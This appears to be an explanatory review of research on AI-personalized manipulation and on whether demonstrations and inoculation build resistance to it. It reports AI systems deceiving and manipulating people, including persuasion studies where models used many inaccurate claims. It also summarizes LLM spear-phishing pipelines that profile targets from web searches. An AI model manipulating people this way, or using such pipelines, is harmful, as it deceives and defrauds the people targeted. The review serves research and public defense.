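# Can Demonstrations Inoculate People Against AI-Personalized Manipulation?

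## What the question asks and how resistance is measured

AI-personalized manipulation is influence by an AI system that uses inferred facts about a person to exploit a weakness or hide its purpose. The facts come from an AI-built profile, which contains the traits, circumstances and interests that a model infers from someone's posts, chats or clicks. One proposed defense is a demonstration, in which people see what a manipulator could do to them in a safe, staged setting and then learn how it worked. This is meant to help them resist real manipulation later. The idea comes from psychological inoculation, a line of research on building resistance to persuasion by exposing people to weak doses of it.

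Ian Krietzberg, a technology reporter for the news site TheStreet, went through such a demonstration in early 2024 and described it in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024). CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches officials and the public about AI with live software, ran the session. Its founders pasted the address of Krietzberg's LinkedIn page into their tool and chose a subpoena as the theme. Thirty seconds later they had a 300-word email in passable legal language about an invented case, which implicated a real co-worker from his LinkedIn network. A link under the signature, supposedly to the sender's LinkedIn profile, led to a copy of LinkedIn built to steal passwords, so the trap worked best on careful readers who checked the sender. The founders explained the trick as they went. The public version, CivAI's *The Future of Phishing*, accepts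 only celebrities and fictional characters as targets, but it also shows how the AI system gathers information on the target and lists ways to approach them before it writes the email.

Lucas Hansen, a founder of CivAI, told Krietzberg that the threat "hits qualitatively differently when you see it for yourself." Krietzberg agreed. He had written about AI for months and learned no new facts, yet more than once he stared at the screen in shocked silence. CivAI also hopes that people who understand what AI can do will make better decisions. Krietzberg's shock does not show that he did, and the article does not report how he handled suspicious emails afterward.

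For the demonstration to protect him, he first has to feel that the threat applies to him. Later, unprompted, he has to recognize a tailored message that may look nothing like a subpoena (CivAI's examples include a brand partnership for an athlete and a conference invitation for a professor). He then has to keep the message from shifting his beliefs in the direction the manipulator wants, and act accordingly by leaving the link alone or checking the sender through another channel. He has to keep doing this for months without coming to distrust everything in his inbox.

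People can complete one of these steps and fail the next. In earlier research on disclosure, some people recognized manipulation but behaved as before, and others felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Partly because of this research, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation.

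### Persuasion, manipulation and personalization

Persuasion is the broadest of the three terms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, uses it for any influence intended to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and succeeds only if the reasons and evidence it offers survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception as a type of manipulation, but treats coercion as separate because it removes options by force. Akbulut and colleagues also hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because the attempt disregards their capacity to decide. They call this process harm, as distinct from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person's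 beliefs or actions change to their detriment.

Both honest arguments and manipulation can be personalized. For example, a health app might use a user's record of high blood pressure to show her what trials have found about salt, which is a personalized but honest argument. If the same app infers that she is lonely and sends her a message hinting that her friends will drift away unless she renews her subscription, that is manipulation.

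Many definitions of manipulation use secrecy as the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test is unreliable. It is unclear what has to stay hidden, and if it is how the message was produced, the test is too broad, because every undeclared AI-written text counts as manipulative. The test also misses manipulation that the target can see, such as an obvious guilt trip. The taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) avoids the problem by listing hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and personalization as separate features, not all of which need to be present.

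Someone who leaves a demonstration believing that tailored messages are dangerous has learned the wrong rule, because she will reject the advice about salt as well as the hint about her friends.

### Inoculation, warnings, nudges and boosts

Psychological inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire devised in the 1960s, combines a warning of an attack with a weakened example and its refutation. In a book excerpt published by CREST, a British center for research on security threats, the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden describes a typical case, a set of short videos about manipulative rhetoric that his team made with Google's Jigsaw unit. The one on false dichotomies opens by warning viewers that someone may try to manipulate their opinion. It then plays a scene from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker declares, "If you're not with me, then you're my enemy," and explains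 why this doesn't follow. CivAI's session only partly fits this definition. It includes a warning and an example, but the example is close to full strength, and how much refutation the audience gets depends on the presenter.

Prebunking covers any intervention that comes before the misleading content. Inoculation is the best-known form, and writers often treat the two words as synonyms. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* uses "pre-bunking" more narrowly, to mean only the refutation half of an inoculation. The broad sense is more useful here because many interventions meant to protect people contain no refutation.

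Forewarning tells people that an influence attempt is coming and leaves them to work out their own answer to it. It is easy to deliver, but it can have unintended effects. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite a 2020 experiment in which a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in both false and true headlines.

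A nudge changes the setting in which people choose but leaves their options open. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite pension plans that enroll employees unless they opt out and cafeterias that put healthier food at eye level. A confirmation prompt that appears before an email program opens a link from a stranger is also a nudge.

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes nudges from boosts, which train a competence that people can then use on their own. A confirmation box protects people only while it is in place, whereas someone who has learned to check senders through a second channel can keep doing so without the designer's help. A demonstration is meant as a boost, so a fair test of it comes later and without reminders. The interface that Smith and colleagues built keeps its labels on the screen throughout, so good results from it do not show that users could manage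 without them.

### Five outcomes that studies often blur

"It worked" can mean at least five things in this literature.

Concern is the easiest outcome to produce and measure. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson had participants use a simulated social network, then offered them an AI model's guesses about who they were. Minutes afterward, a majority said they expected to think more carefully about their online activity, which expresses both concern and an intention.

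Recognition is the ability to pick out a manipulative item when asked, so people taking a recognition quiz already know there is something to spot. Van der Linden's team ran its inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements and gave users a quiz question within 24 hours. Those who had seen a video did about 5 to 10 per cent better at spotting misleading content.

Attitude change is how far a message moves someone's beliefs, and a smaller change means more resistance. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for one side.

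Behavior is what people do when something is at stake. After the final rating, the same participants faced two more requests, to commit in principle to an action and to commit money. Phishing research measures behavior by whether people click or type a password.

Trust in honest content is the outcome researchers most easily forget to measure, since measuring it requires including honest items in the test. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* calls for more research on whether inoculation raises general skepticism instead of improving judgment.

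Researchers compare such different measures on one scale using the standardized effect size d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores within a group. In a study by Smith and colleagues, 488 participants asked a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective for advice. Those without the labels moved an average of 15.30 points toward that objective (standard deviation 25.00), compared with 3.30 points for those with the labels (standard deviation 22.59). The difference is 12 points and the pooled standard deviation is about 23.8, so d is about 0.5.

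The paper's abstract gives the same result as "78% less belief shift," which is also correct but leaves a rather different impression. If the scores follow bell curves, d = 0.5 means that a randomly chosen person who had the labels would shift less than a randomly chosen person without them about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the labels had no effect. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, call a d of 0.45 medium and one of 0.125 very small, which gives a rough guide to size.

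*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation (d = −0.36) and raised belief in real information (d = 0.20). It had no significant effect on people's intention to share misinformation, which is itself different from actual sharing. Two studies of the same intervention could therefore reach different conclusions if one measured only belief and the other only sharing. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, describes a similar problem with literacy programs, whose studies are hard to compare because they measure different things.

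### Discernment and suspicion

Recognition of manipulation and trust in honest content need to be measured together, because a person can score perfectly on recognition by calling everything manipulative. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell manipulative content from honest content and how readily they call something manipulative. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* gives the example of radar operators, who must decide whether a blip is a plane or static. Operators may spot more planes because they are better at telling planes from static, or merely because they are quicker to say "plane."

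In a hypothetical test that mixes manipulative and honest messages, a person flags 60% of the manipulative ones (hits) and 30% of the honest ones (false alarms) before training. After training, she flags 80% and 50%. A study that counted only hits would report a gain of 20 percentage points and miss the equal rise in false alarms.

The theory assumes that each message gives her some impression of how manipulative it is, and that she flags whatever exceeds a cutoff. Impressions vary, so honest and manipulative messages form two overlapping bell curves. Her discernment, or sensitivity, is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime", a different quantity from the effect size d). Her response bias depends on where she puts the cutoff, or criterion, written c:

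d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(30%) is about −0.52. Before training, d′ is 0.25 + 0.52, or about 0.78 using unrounded values, and c is about +0.14. After training, d′ is 0.84 and c is −0.42. Her discernment has barely changed, but the negative c means she now leans toward calling things manipulative.

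| | Manipulative items flagged | Honest items flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| After training | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| A trainee who discerns better | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |

The last row describes an imaginary trainee who catches fewer manipulative messages than the woman in the example but is much better at telling manipulative messages from non-manipulative ones.

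When most messages are honest, greater suspicion can add many more false alarms than correct catches. Suppose 5 of every 100 messages are manipulative. Before training, the woman catches 3 of them and wrongly flags about 28 honest ones. Afterwards, she catches 4 and wrongly flags about 47, so each flag is less likely to be right. Seabrooke and colleagues argue similarly that because most people see far more true news stories than false ones, an intervention that increases doubt about both equally would probably do harm at scale.

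Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treat true news as the signal, so a higher c, or more "conservative" responding, means more suspicion. This is the reverse of the example above. They prefer receiver operating characteristic analysis, which plots hits against false alarms at every point of a rating scale and does not require the two bell curves to have the same width.

They used that method to reanalyze five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two browser games meant to inoculate players against misinformation. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players got no better at telling them apart and called more headlines of both kinds false. For one experiment with 198 participants, Seabrooke and colleagues list effects among players of d = 0.09 on discernment and d = 0.47 on response bias. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *A signal detection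 theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They find that games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Van der Linden, who helped create *Bad News*, is a co-author. Both analyses were possible because the experiments included true headlines. A study that tests people only on manipulative messages has no false-alarm rate, so neither d′ nor c can be calculated.

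## How AI tailors a message to a person, and how much the tailoring adds

Personal details are part of what makes AI-written phishing dangerous. In political persuasion, however, experiments that compared tailored messages with equally good untailored ones have mostly found that the tailoring added little. A demonstration like CivAI's emphasizes personal details, so its audience is likely to conclude that they are what makes AI-written messages dangerous in both cases.

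### From traces to a tailored message

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a complete phishing attack on the staff of a German university as part of the university's own phishing training. They started with only email addresses. For each address, a program ran a Google search and downloaded the first five results. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) picked out the passages about that person, and another model condensed them into a profile. A third model chose a plausible sender from a set of invented ones, such as a conference organizer, and a version of the same model wrote the email. This took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents per person, using models that anyone can download. About half of the 7,741 employees had enough public information online for this process to work.

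Those profiles mostly restated what the web pages contained. Language models can also infer facts that nobody wrote down. *Position* (2025) recounts an early result from 2024, in which Staab and colleagues showed that a model could work out people's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. Newer tests define the task more precisely. In *GraphProfiler* (2026), a model must infer traits such as age, income and birthplace from a few of a person's texts. It may use indirect clues, such as a mention of retirement or of children's ages, but not stereotypes, and it may answer "Unknown." In *InferPriv* (2026), the model sees a single outgoing message and gets three guesses at the private fact behind it. If someone asks a conference organizer for a particular meal, for example, a correct guess might be the religion or illness that explains the request, but not the meal itself.

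*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), which is about blocking such guesses, defines the attacker's goal as getting as many of them right as possible:

score = Σ (over people) Σ (over traits) 1[guess = truth]

The last term is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that gets four of a person's five traits right scores 4. This score weights every trait equally, but a manipulator may need to know only one, such as a recent bereavement, and isn't hindered by wrong guesses about traits the message never mentions.

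AI can find public facts about a person more easily than it can guess what they have kept private. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested the easier task. They recruited 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, and had an AI agent search the web for information about 51 of them. The researchers judged the resulting profiles accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the agent found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described someone else.

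A target's response to the first message gives an attacker new information for tailoring the next one. Heiding and colleagues' phishing tool records who clicks, and an attacker can use that record to revise the next round of emails. A chatbot learns much more, because people reply in sentences. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some talked to a model that received summaries of their earlier sessions, some to a model with a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the rest to a model with no personal information. All three groups disclosed more as the days passed, but disclosure rose slightly faster among people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Memory may therefore help a chatbot gather more personal information.

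### What tailoring adds to persuasion

A fair test of tailoring compares the same model on the same task with and without personal data. Few researchers had run one until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalization.

Early experiments tended to favor microtargeting, which means sending people different messages according to their inferred traits. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, to rewrite political Facebook ads for people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes an appetite for novelty. About 800 British participants per model rated ten ads for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. Ads that matched the reader's personality scored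 slightly higher. With ChatGPT's ads, each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and ad lowered the rating by 0.03. With GPT-3's ads, the effect was 0.01 and not statistically significant.

Matz and colleagues reported broader effects in the same year. According to *Tailored to you*, they had ChatGPT match messages to people's personality or political ideology, and the matched messages raised people's willingness to pay or donate as well as their ratings. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this result with large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt. A win over human debaters doesn't by itself show what the personal data contributed, since GPT-4 differs from a human in many other ways.

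Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) made the fairer comparison in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments with more than 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 tried to change people's minds about immigration or about what teachers may say in class. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their traits and beliefs. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which either argued directly or drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a 1-point gain from tailoring, which would be a quarter or more of the total effect.

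Measuring a gain that small takes a far larger sample. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three ways of personalizing. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party, to train either the model itself or a second model that chose the most persuasive of several candidate replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

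Other changes to the model or its instructions did much more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
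| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Each row has its own baseline, so the gains cannot be added together. An average conversation in these experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points, about twenty times what personal data added. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims, and many of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

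Newer models persuade even better, apparently for the same reason. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. The restricted AI could still adapt its replies to the person, so its advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver.

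### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. In 2024, Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an ad seemed, whereas Argyle's and Hackenburg's teams measured how much people's opinions changed. These measures are only loosely related. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions, so one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing whether they donated.

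The measured effect of tailoring also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. Simchon's participants saw ads written for people either high or low in openness, so the study compared matched ads with mismatched ones, not with a neutral ad. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one. The difference between matched and mismatched messages can therefore overstate the benefit of tailoring, because part of it may come from the mismatched message doing worse than a generic one would.

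Tailoring may also fail because it uses the wrong traits. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) sets out Teeny and Matz's argument that fitting a message to someone's demographics won't make it more persuasive if those demographics don't matter to them. Teeny and Matz expect tailoring to work better when it uses deeper characteristics, such as personality or moral values. This could explain why giving the models nine demographic and political facts about each participant helped so little in the 2025 experiments. However, those models also had each participant's own reasons for their opinion, which should have been more useful.

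Conversation complicates the comparison further, because even a model without a profile responds to what the person writes. The "untailored" conversations in the 2025 experiments were therefore partly tailored, and tailoring may account for some of the 3-point advantage of conversation over a static message. How much is hard to estimate. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, and the slowed-down AI in the 2026 experiments lost much of its effect even though it was still holding a conversation.

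A deeper limitation is that these tests covered only personalized argument, in which the models used people's age, party and opinions to argue openly for a policy. AI-personalized manipulation would exploit something like debt, grief or loneliness, and the 0.43-point figure does not measure how well that works.

### Phishing written for one person

Spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) is closer to real manipulation because the message hides its purpose. Researchers can measure its success by counting clicks.

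Heiding and colleagues sent each of their 101 volunteers one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for fully automated AI emails, 56% for AI emails that a human could correct, and 54% for an email written by human experts. The AI emails, which were built on each person's own work and interests, did far better than the ordinary phishing email but only about as well as the expert one. The experts had sent their whole group of about 25 the same invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, which suited students and researchers in general. The tie is therefore no evidence that the extra personal detail helped, and only weak evidence that it was useless, because with groups this small either rate could easily be off by 20 points.

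The German field experiment was much larger. Its AI-tailored emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. Czybik and colleagues describe this as almost triple the click rate, but everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. About 600 people with public information also got generic emails, and they clicked more often than those without it, at average rates of about 7% for the AI-written version and 5% for the human-written one. Tailoring raised clicks by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 compared with those rates. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the tailored emails were mostly academic invitations and requests, while the generic ones were a password reset and a staff survey.

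Longer profiles did not make the tailored emails more effective. Only 6.3% of people with the longest profiles clicked, about half the rate among people with short or medium profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and strayed further from the person's interests. A human expert with the same five web pages and seven minutes per target got 24.2% of 99 recipients to click. The small models in this experiment evidently tailored emails far less effectively than is possible, and better models may match the expert.

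Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 American workers at four levels of personalization. The lowest level used only the person's workplace. The next levels added name and job title, then responsibilities, and finally a real co-worker and a shared project. Each step up made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28% the odds that participants said they would click, so those odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Participants knew that every email was fake, so these numbers measure their judgments, not their behavior in a real inbox. They explained that details matching their role and routine made an email credible, while a wrong or vague detail, or a request that would normally arrive through another channel, made it look fake.

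### What a demonstration should warn about

If personal data adds half a point to a conversation that moves opinion by nine, a demonstration centered on an AI-generated profile warns people about the smaller part of the threat. It may teach them to watch for messages that use too much personal information, but it gives them no reason to be wary of a chatbot that has no data about them and makes twenty confident claims, several of them false. For political persuasion, they would probably gain more from learning to check those claims.

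Scams are the best argument for showing people the profile anyway, because a scammer only needs the target to make one mistake, not to change their mind. At the German university's rates, an attacker who sends 1,000 tailored emails spends about $30 and gets around 100 clicks, compared with 50 to 70 from generic emails to similar people. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to research and write to each target by hand, which used to limit such attacks to targets valuable enough to justify the time. A demonstration can correct people's assumption that nobody would bother to tailor a scam to them. But the experts' single email suggests that people should also see a message that merely suits their job or situation. Otherwise they may expect a dangerous email to be full of private facts.

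Long relationships with chatbots are another reason for concern, though the effects found so far are small. In *Tailored to you*, people felt closer to the chatbot each day whether or not it knew anything about them. Personalization did not make them accept more impossible suggestions, but in an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17). The study lasted five days and its chatbots were not designed to exploit anyone, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from a companion chatbot that someone has confided in for a year. Such an effect might build up over many messages. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), fitting a message to the reader's personality made no detectable difference to ratings of that message, but people who had received more fitted messages overall rated them as more personal.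 It is unclear whether the messages caused this or some people respond better to such wording.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use and invited those who already used another AI to import a summary of their preferences. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. The subject seldom came up, and four in ten of the targeted participants never encountered it. Because the comparison group had the same kind of assistant, the experiment measures the effect of hidden persuasion, not the effect of the chatbot's familiarity with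 the user. A chatbot would also have many more chances to influence someone on subjects she consults it about, such as her marriage or her money, than on economic policy.

Small effects can still matter across a large population. Simchon and colleagues estimated in 2024 that fitting political ads to people's personality would persuade an additional 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw them. Their simulation counted someone as persuaded if their rating of the ad crossed the midpoint of the scale, which is far from changing their vote, so the true number is probably much lower. Velez and colleagues also note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. This is a good reason for election authorities and AI companies to take tailoring seriously, but a weaker reason to train individuals against it, because removing an effect of half a point does little for any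 one person, and the training can easily do her more harm by making her suspicious of honest messages.

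## How inoculation builds resistance

Whether training protects people or only makes them suspicious depends on what it changes in them. Inoculation theory has the most detailed account of how training might protect them. It was first applied to beliefs that nobody was attacking. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard an argument against yearly medical checkups is sure they are a good idea but has never had to defend that view. McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to infection.

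A weak attack on a belief gives the person who holds it a reason to prepare a defense. Psychologists call the person's realization that the belief is vulnerable "threat." It can come from the counterarguments themselves or from an explicit warning. The treatment then refutes those counterarguments, which makes them less plausible when the person meets them again at full strength. McGuire also expected that people who knew a belief was open to attack would look for their own arguments to support it.

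### McGuire's experiment

McGuire tested this on 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois, who thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They read messages of about 600 words on four health beliefs that almost everyone around them accepted, and underlined the main point of each paragraph. One belief was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A refutational message raised two objections, including that universal checkups would swamp medical facilities, and explained why both were wrong. A supportive message gave only reasons for the belief, such as that checkups catch illness early. The attack argued against checkups with what looked like factual evidence. It used either the objections the student had already seen refuted or two new ones.

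The students then marked how far they agreed with each belief on a scale from 1 to 15. These are the averages when the defense came before the attack:

| Defense | No attack | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive message | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational message | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

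Undefended beliefs lost 2.5 points. A refutation prevented almost all of this loss when the attack repeated the refuted objections, but none of it when the objections were new. When nobody attacked the belief, the supportive message raised agreement more than any other treatment, but it gave very little protection against an attack. McGuire concluded that a treatment's immediate effect is a poor predictor of the resistance it produces, which is a good reason not to judge a demonstration by how people feel when it ends.

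Students who read both messages held up fairly well against new objections. McGuire's explanation was that the refutation motivated them to defend the belief and the supportive message gave them material to use. In two earlier studies, refutation alone had protected people against new objections, but the attack came two days or a week later. He suspected that people need time to find their own arguments, and that their motivation to look for them then fades. If he was right, a test given minutes after a demonstration could underestimate how well people will cope with an unfamiliar trick a few days later.

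*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment, run with Demetrios Papageorgis, on 679 Dutch students. Two to seven days after the treatment, the students read attacks on the beliefs that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education matters. Agreement fell by 2.22 points among untreated students, by 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments, and by 1.40 among inoculated students, who had read refutations. Inoculation therefore prevented a little over a third of the loss. It worked better for education than for antibiotics, where inoculated students had no statistically reliable advantage over untreated ones. The antibiotics texts were more than sixty years old, which may have made their arguments less convincing.

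For the replication, Fransen and colleagues also asked a group of students about the old health truisms, and none of the beliefs reached the level of agreement that had made it a truism. This is a problem because McGuire doubted that his findings would hold for controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to collect supporting arguments, and they may avoid reading refutations because these remind them of the objections.

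Inoculation has nevertheless worked across a wide range of topics. Average effects from a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, as cited by Fransen and colleagues, convert to a d of about 0.4 over no treatment and 0.2 over supportive arguments. The replication found an advantage over no treatment of the same size. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), the meta-analysis also found that protection extended to arguments the treatment had not covered. It excludes McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics. Only about half of its studies compared inoculation with supportive arguments, so there is less evidence that refutation provides protection that supportive arguments can't.

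### Training people to recognize techniques

McGuire's method, now called issue-based inoculation, requires the trainer to know in advance which belief will come under attack. Technique-based inoculation instead teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques that recur across topics, such as scapegoating or false dichotomies. One video can then prepare viewers for messages about vaccines, immigration and crime, and its makers don't have to settle what is true about any of those topics.

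Fransen and colleagues argue that technique training works through a different process from the one McGuire studied. McGuire's treatment strengthened a belief people already held, whereas technique training teaches them to classify messages. Someone can classify a message as manipulative and still be persuaded by it. McGuire also measured attitude change, while most studies of technique training measure whether people recognize manipulation.

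Inoculation can also be passive, where people read a text or watch a video, or active, where they produce a refutation or the manipulation itself. In *Bad News*, the browser game on which the two reanalyses reached such different conclusions, players act as a creator of misinformation and learn six common strategies (*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*). *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,188 people, in which 15 minutes of play gave participants some resistance to real misinformation that had gone viral. The researchers recruited them through the game's own platform, so the result may not hold for people with no interest in the subject.

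Bingbing Zhang has applied both formats to political deepfakes (fabricated recordings of politicians), using a text for the passive version and a game for the active one. Deepfakes suit this training because they are always fake, whereas a tailored message can contain only true statements.

Direct comparisons provide little evidence that people learn more from making a manipulative message than from reading about one. McGuire and Papageorgis had some students write during the treatment and others only read. The average results were the same, which is one reason Fransen and colleagues kept only the reading version.

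### The YouTube trial

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest field test of technique training discussed here. The researchers made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique: emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. The *Star Wars* scene comes from one of these videos.

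They first tested the videos in six online experiments with 6,464 Americans, who rated ten invented posts immediately after watching. On average, half of the posts used the manipulation technique taught in the video, and the rest made a similar point without it. The videos helped most with the skill they taught, which was telling which posts used the technique (d = 0.28 to 0.68). They helped less with judging which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.44), and less still with deciding which posts to share (0.10 to 0.34).

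The researchers then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube advertisements. About 5.4 million Americans saw them, and some 967,000 watched for at least 30 seconds. A random 30% of these viewers later saw a single optional question, typically after 18.4 hours. It asked which technique a headline contained. One headline, for example, claimed that the choice was between better education and dealing with street crime. The researchers compared answers from 11,432 viewers with those from 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video.

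Roozenbeek and colleagues put the average gain in recognition at about 5%, the low end of the range van der Linden gave in the CREST book excerpt. On Cohen's h, a scale for comparing two percentages, the gain was 0.09, just below the 0.10 they had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. An h of 0.09 is a gap of at most 4.5 percentage points, so at most one viewer in 22 got the question right because of the video. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

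Every headline in the trial used a manipulation technique, so the trial could not measure how often people see manipulation where there is none, although the online experiments did include neutral posts. At about five cents a view, such a small gain could still be worthwhile for a public campaign, but it would hardly justify a half-hour demonstration.

### Practicing against a chatbot

Unlike an essay or a video, a chatbot can argue with each person individually. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Forty, built on GPT-4o. It first takes the wrong side on a question, such as whether exercise helps mental health, and then steers users toward disproving its claims with their own reasoning.

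Sixty-one participants each completed four lessons, on exercise, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. In one lesson they talked to Forty. In another they researched and wrote refutations of four misconceptions, and in a third they read an essay that supported the true claim. The remaining lesson had no treatment. Each lesson ended with a persuasive piece of misinformation. Participants rated their certainty about the true claim before and after reading the misinformation, on the 15-point scale that McGuire used.

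Certainty fell by 0.5 points after a conversation with the chatbot Forty and by 2.18 points without treatment, a statistically significant difference. It fell by 1.62 points after writing and 1.8 points after reading, but neither result differed significantly from the chatbot's. Szabó and colleagues then adjusted for each participant's natural susceptibility by comparing their loss after each treatment with their loss in the untreated lesson. In this analysis, the chatbot worked better than both reading and writing.

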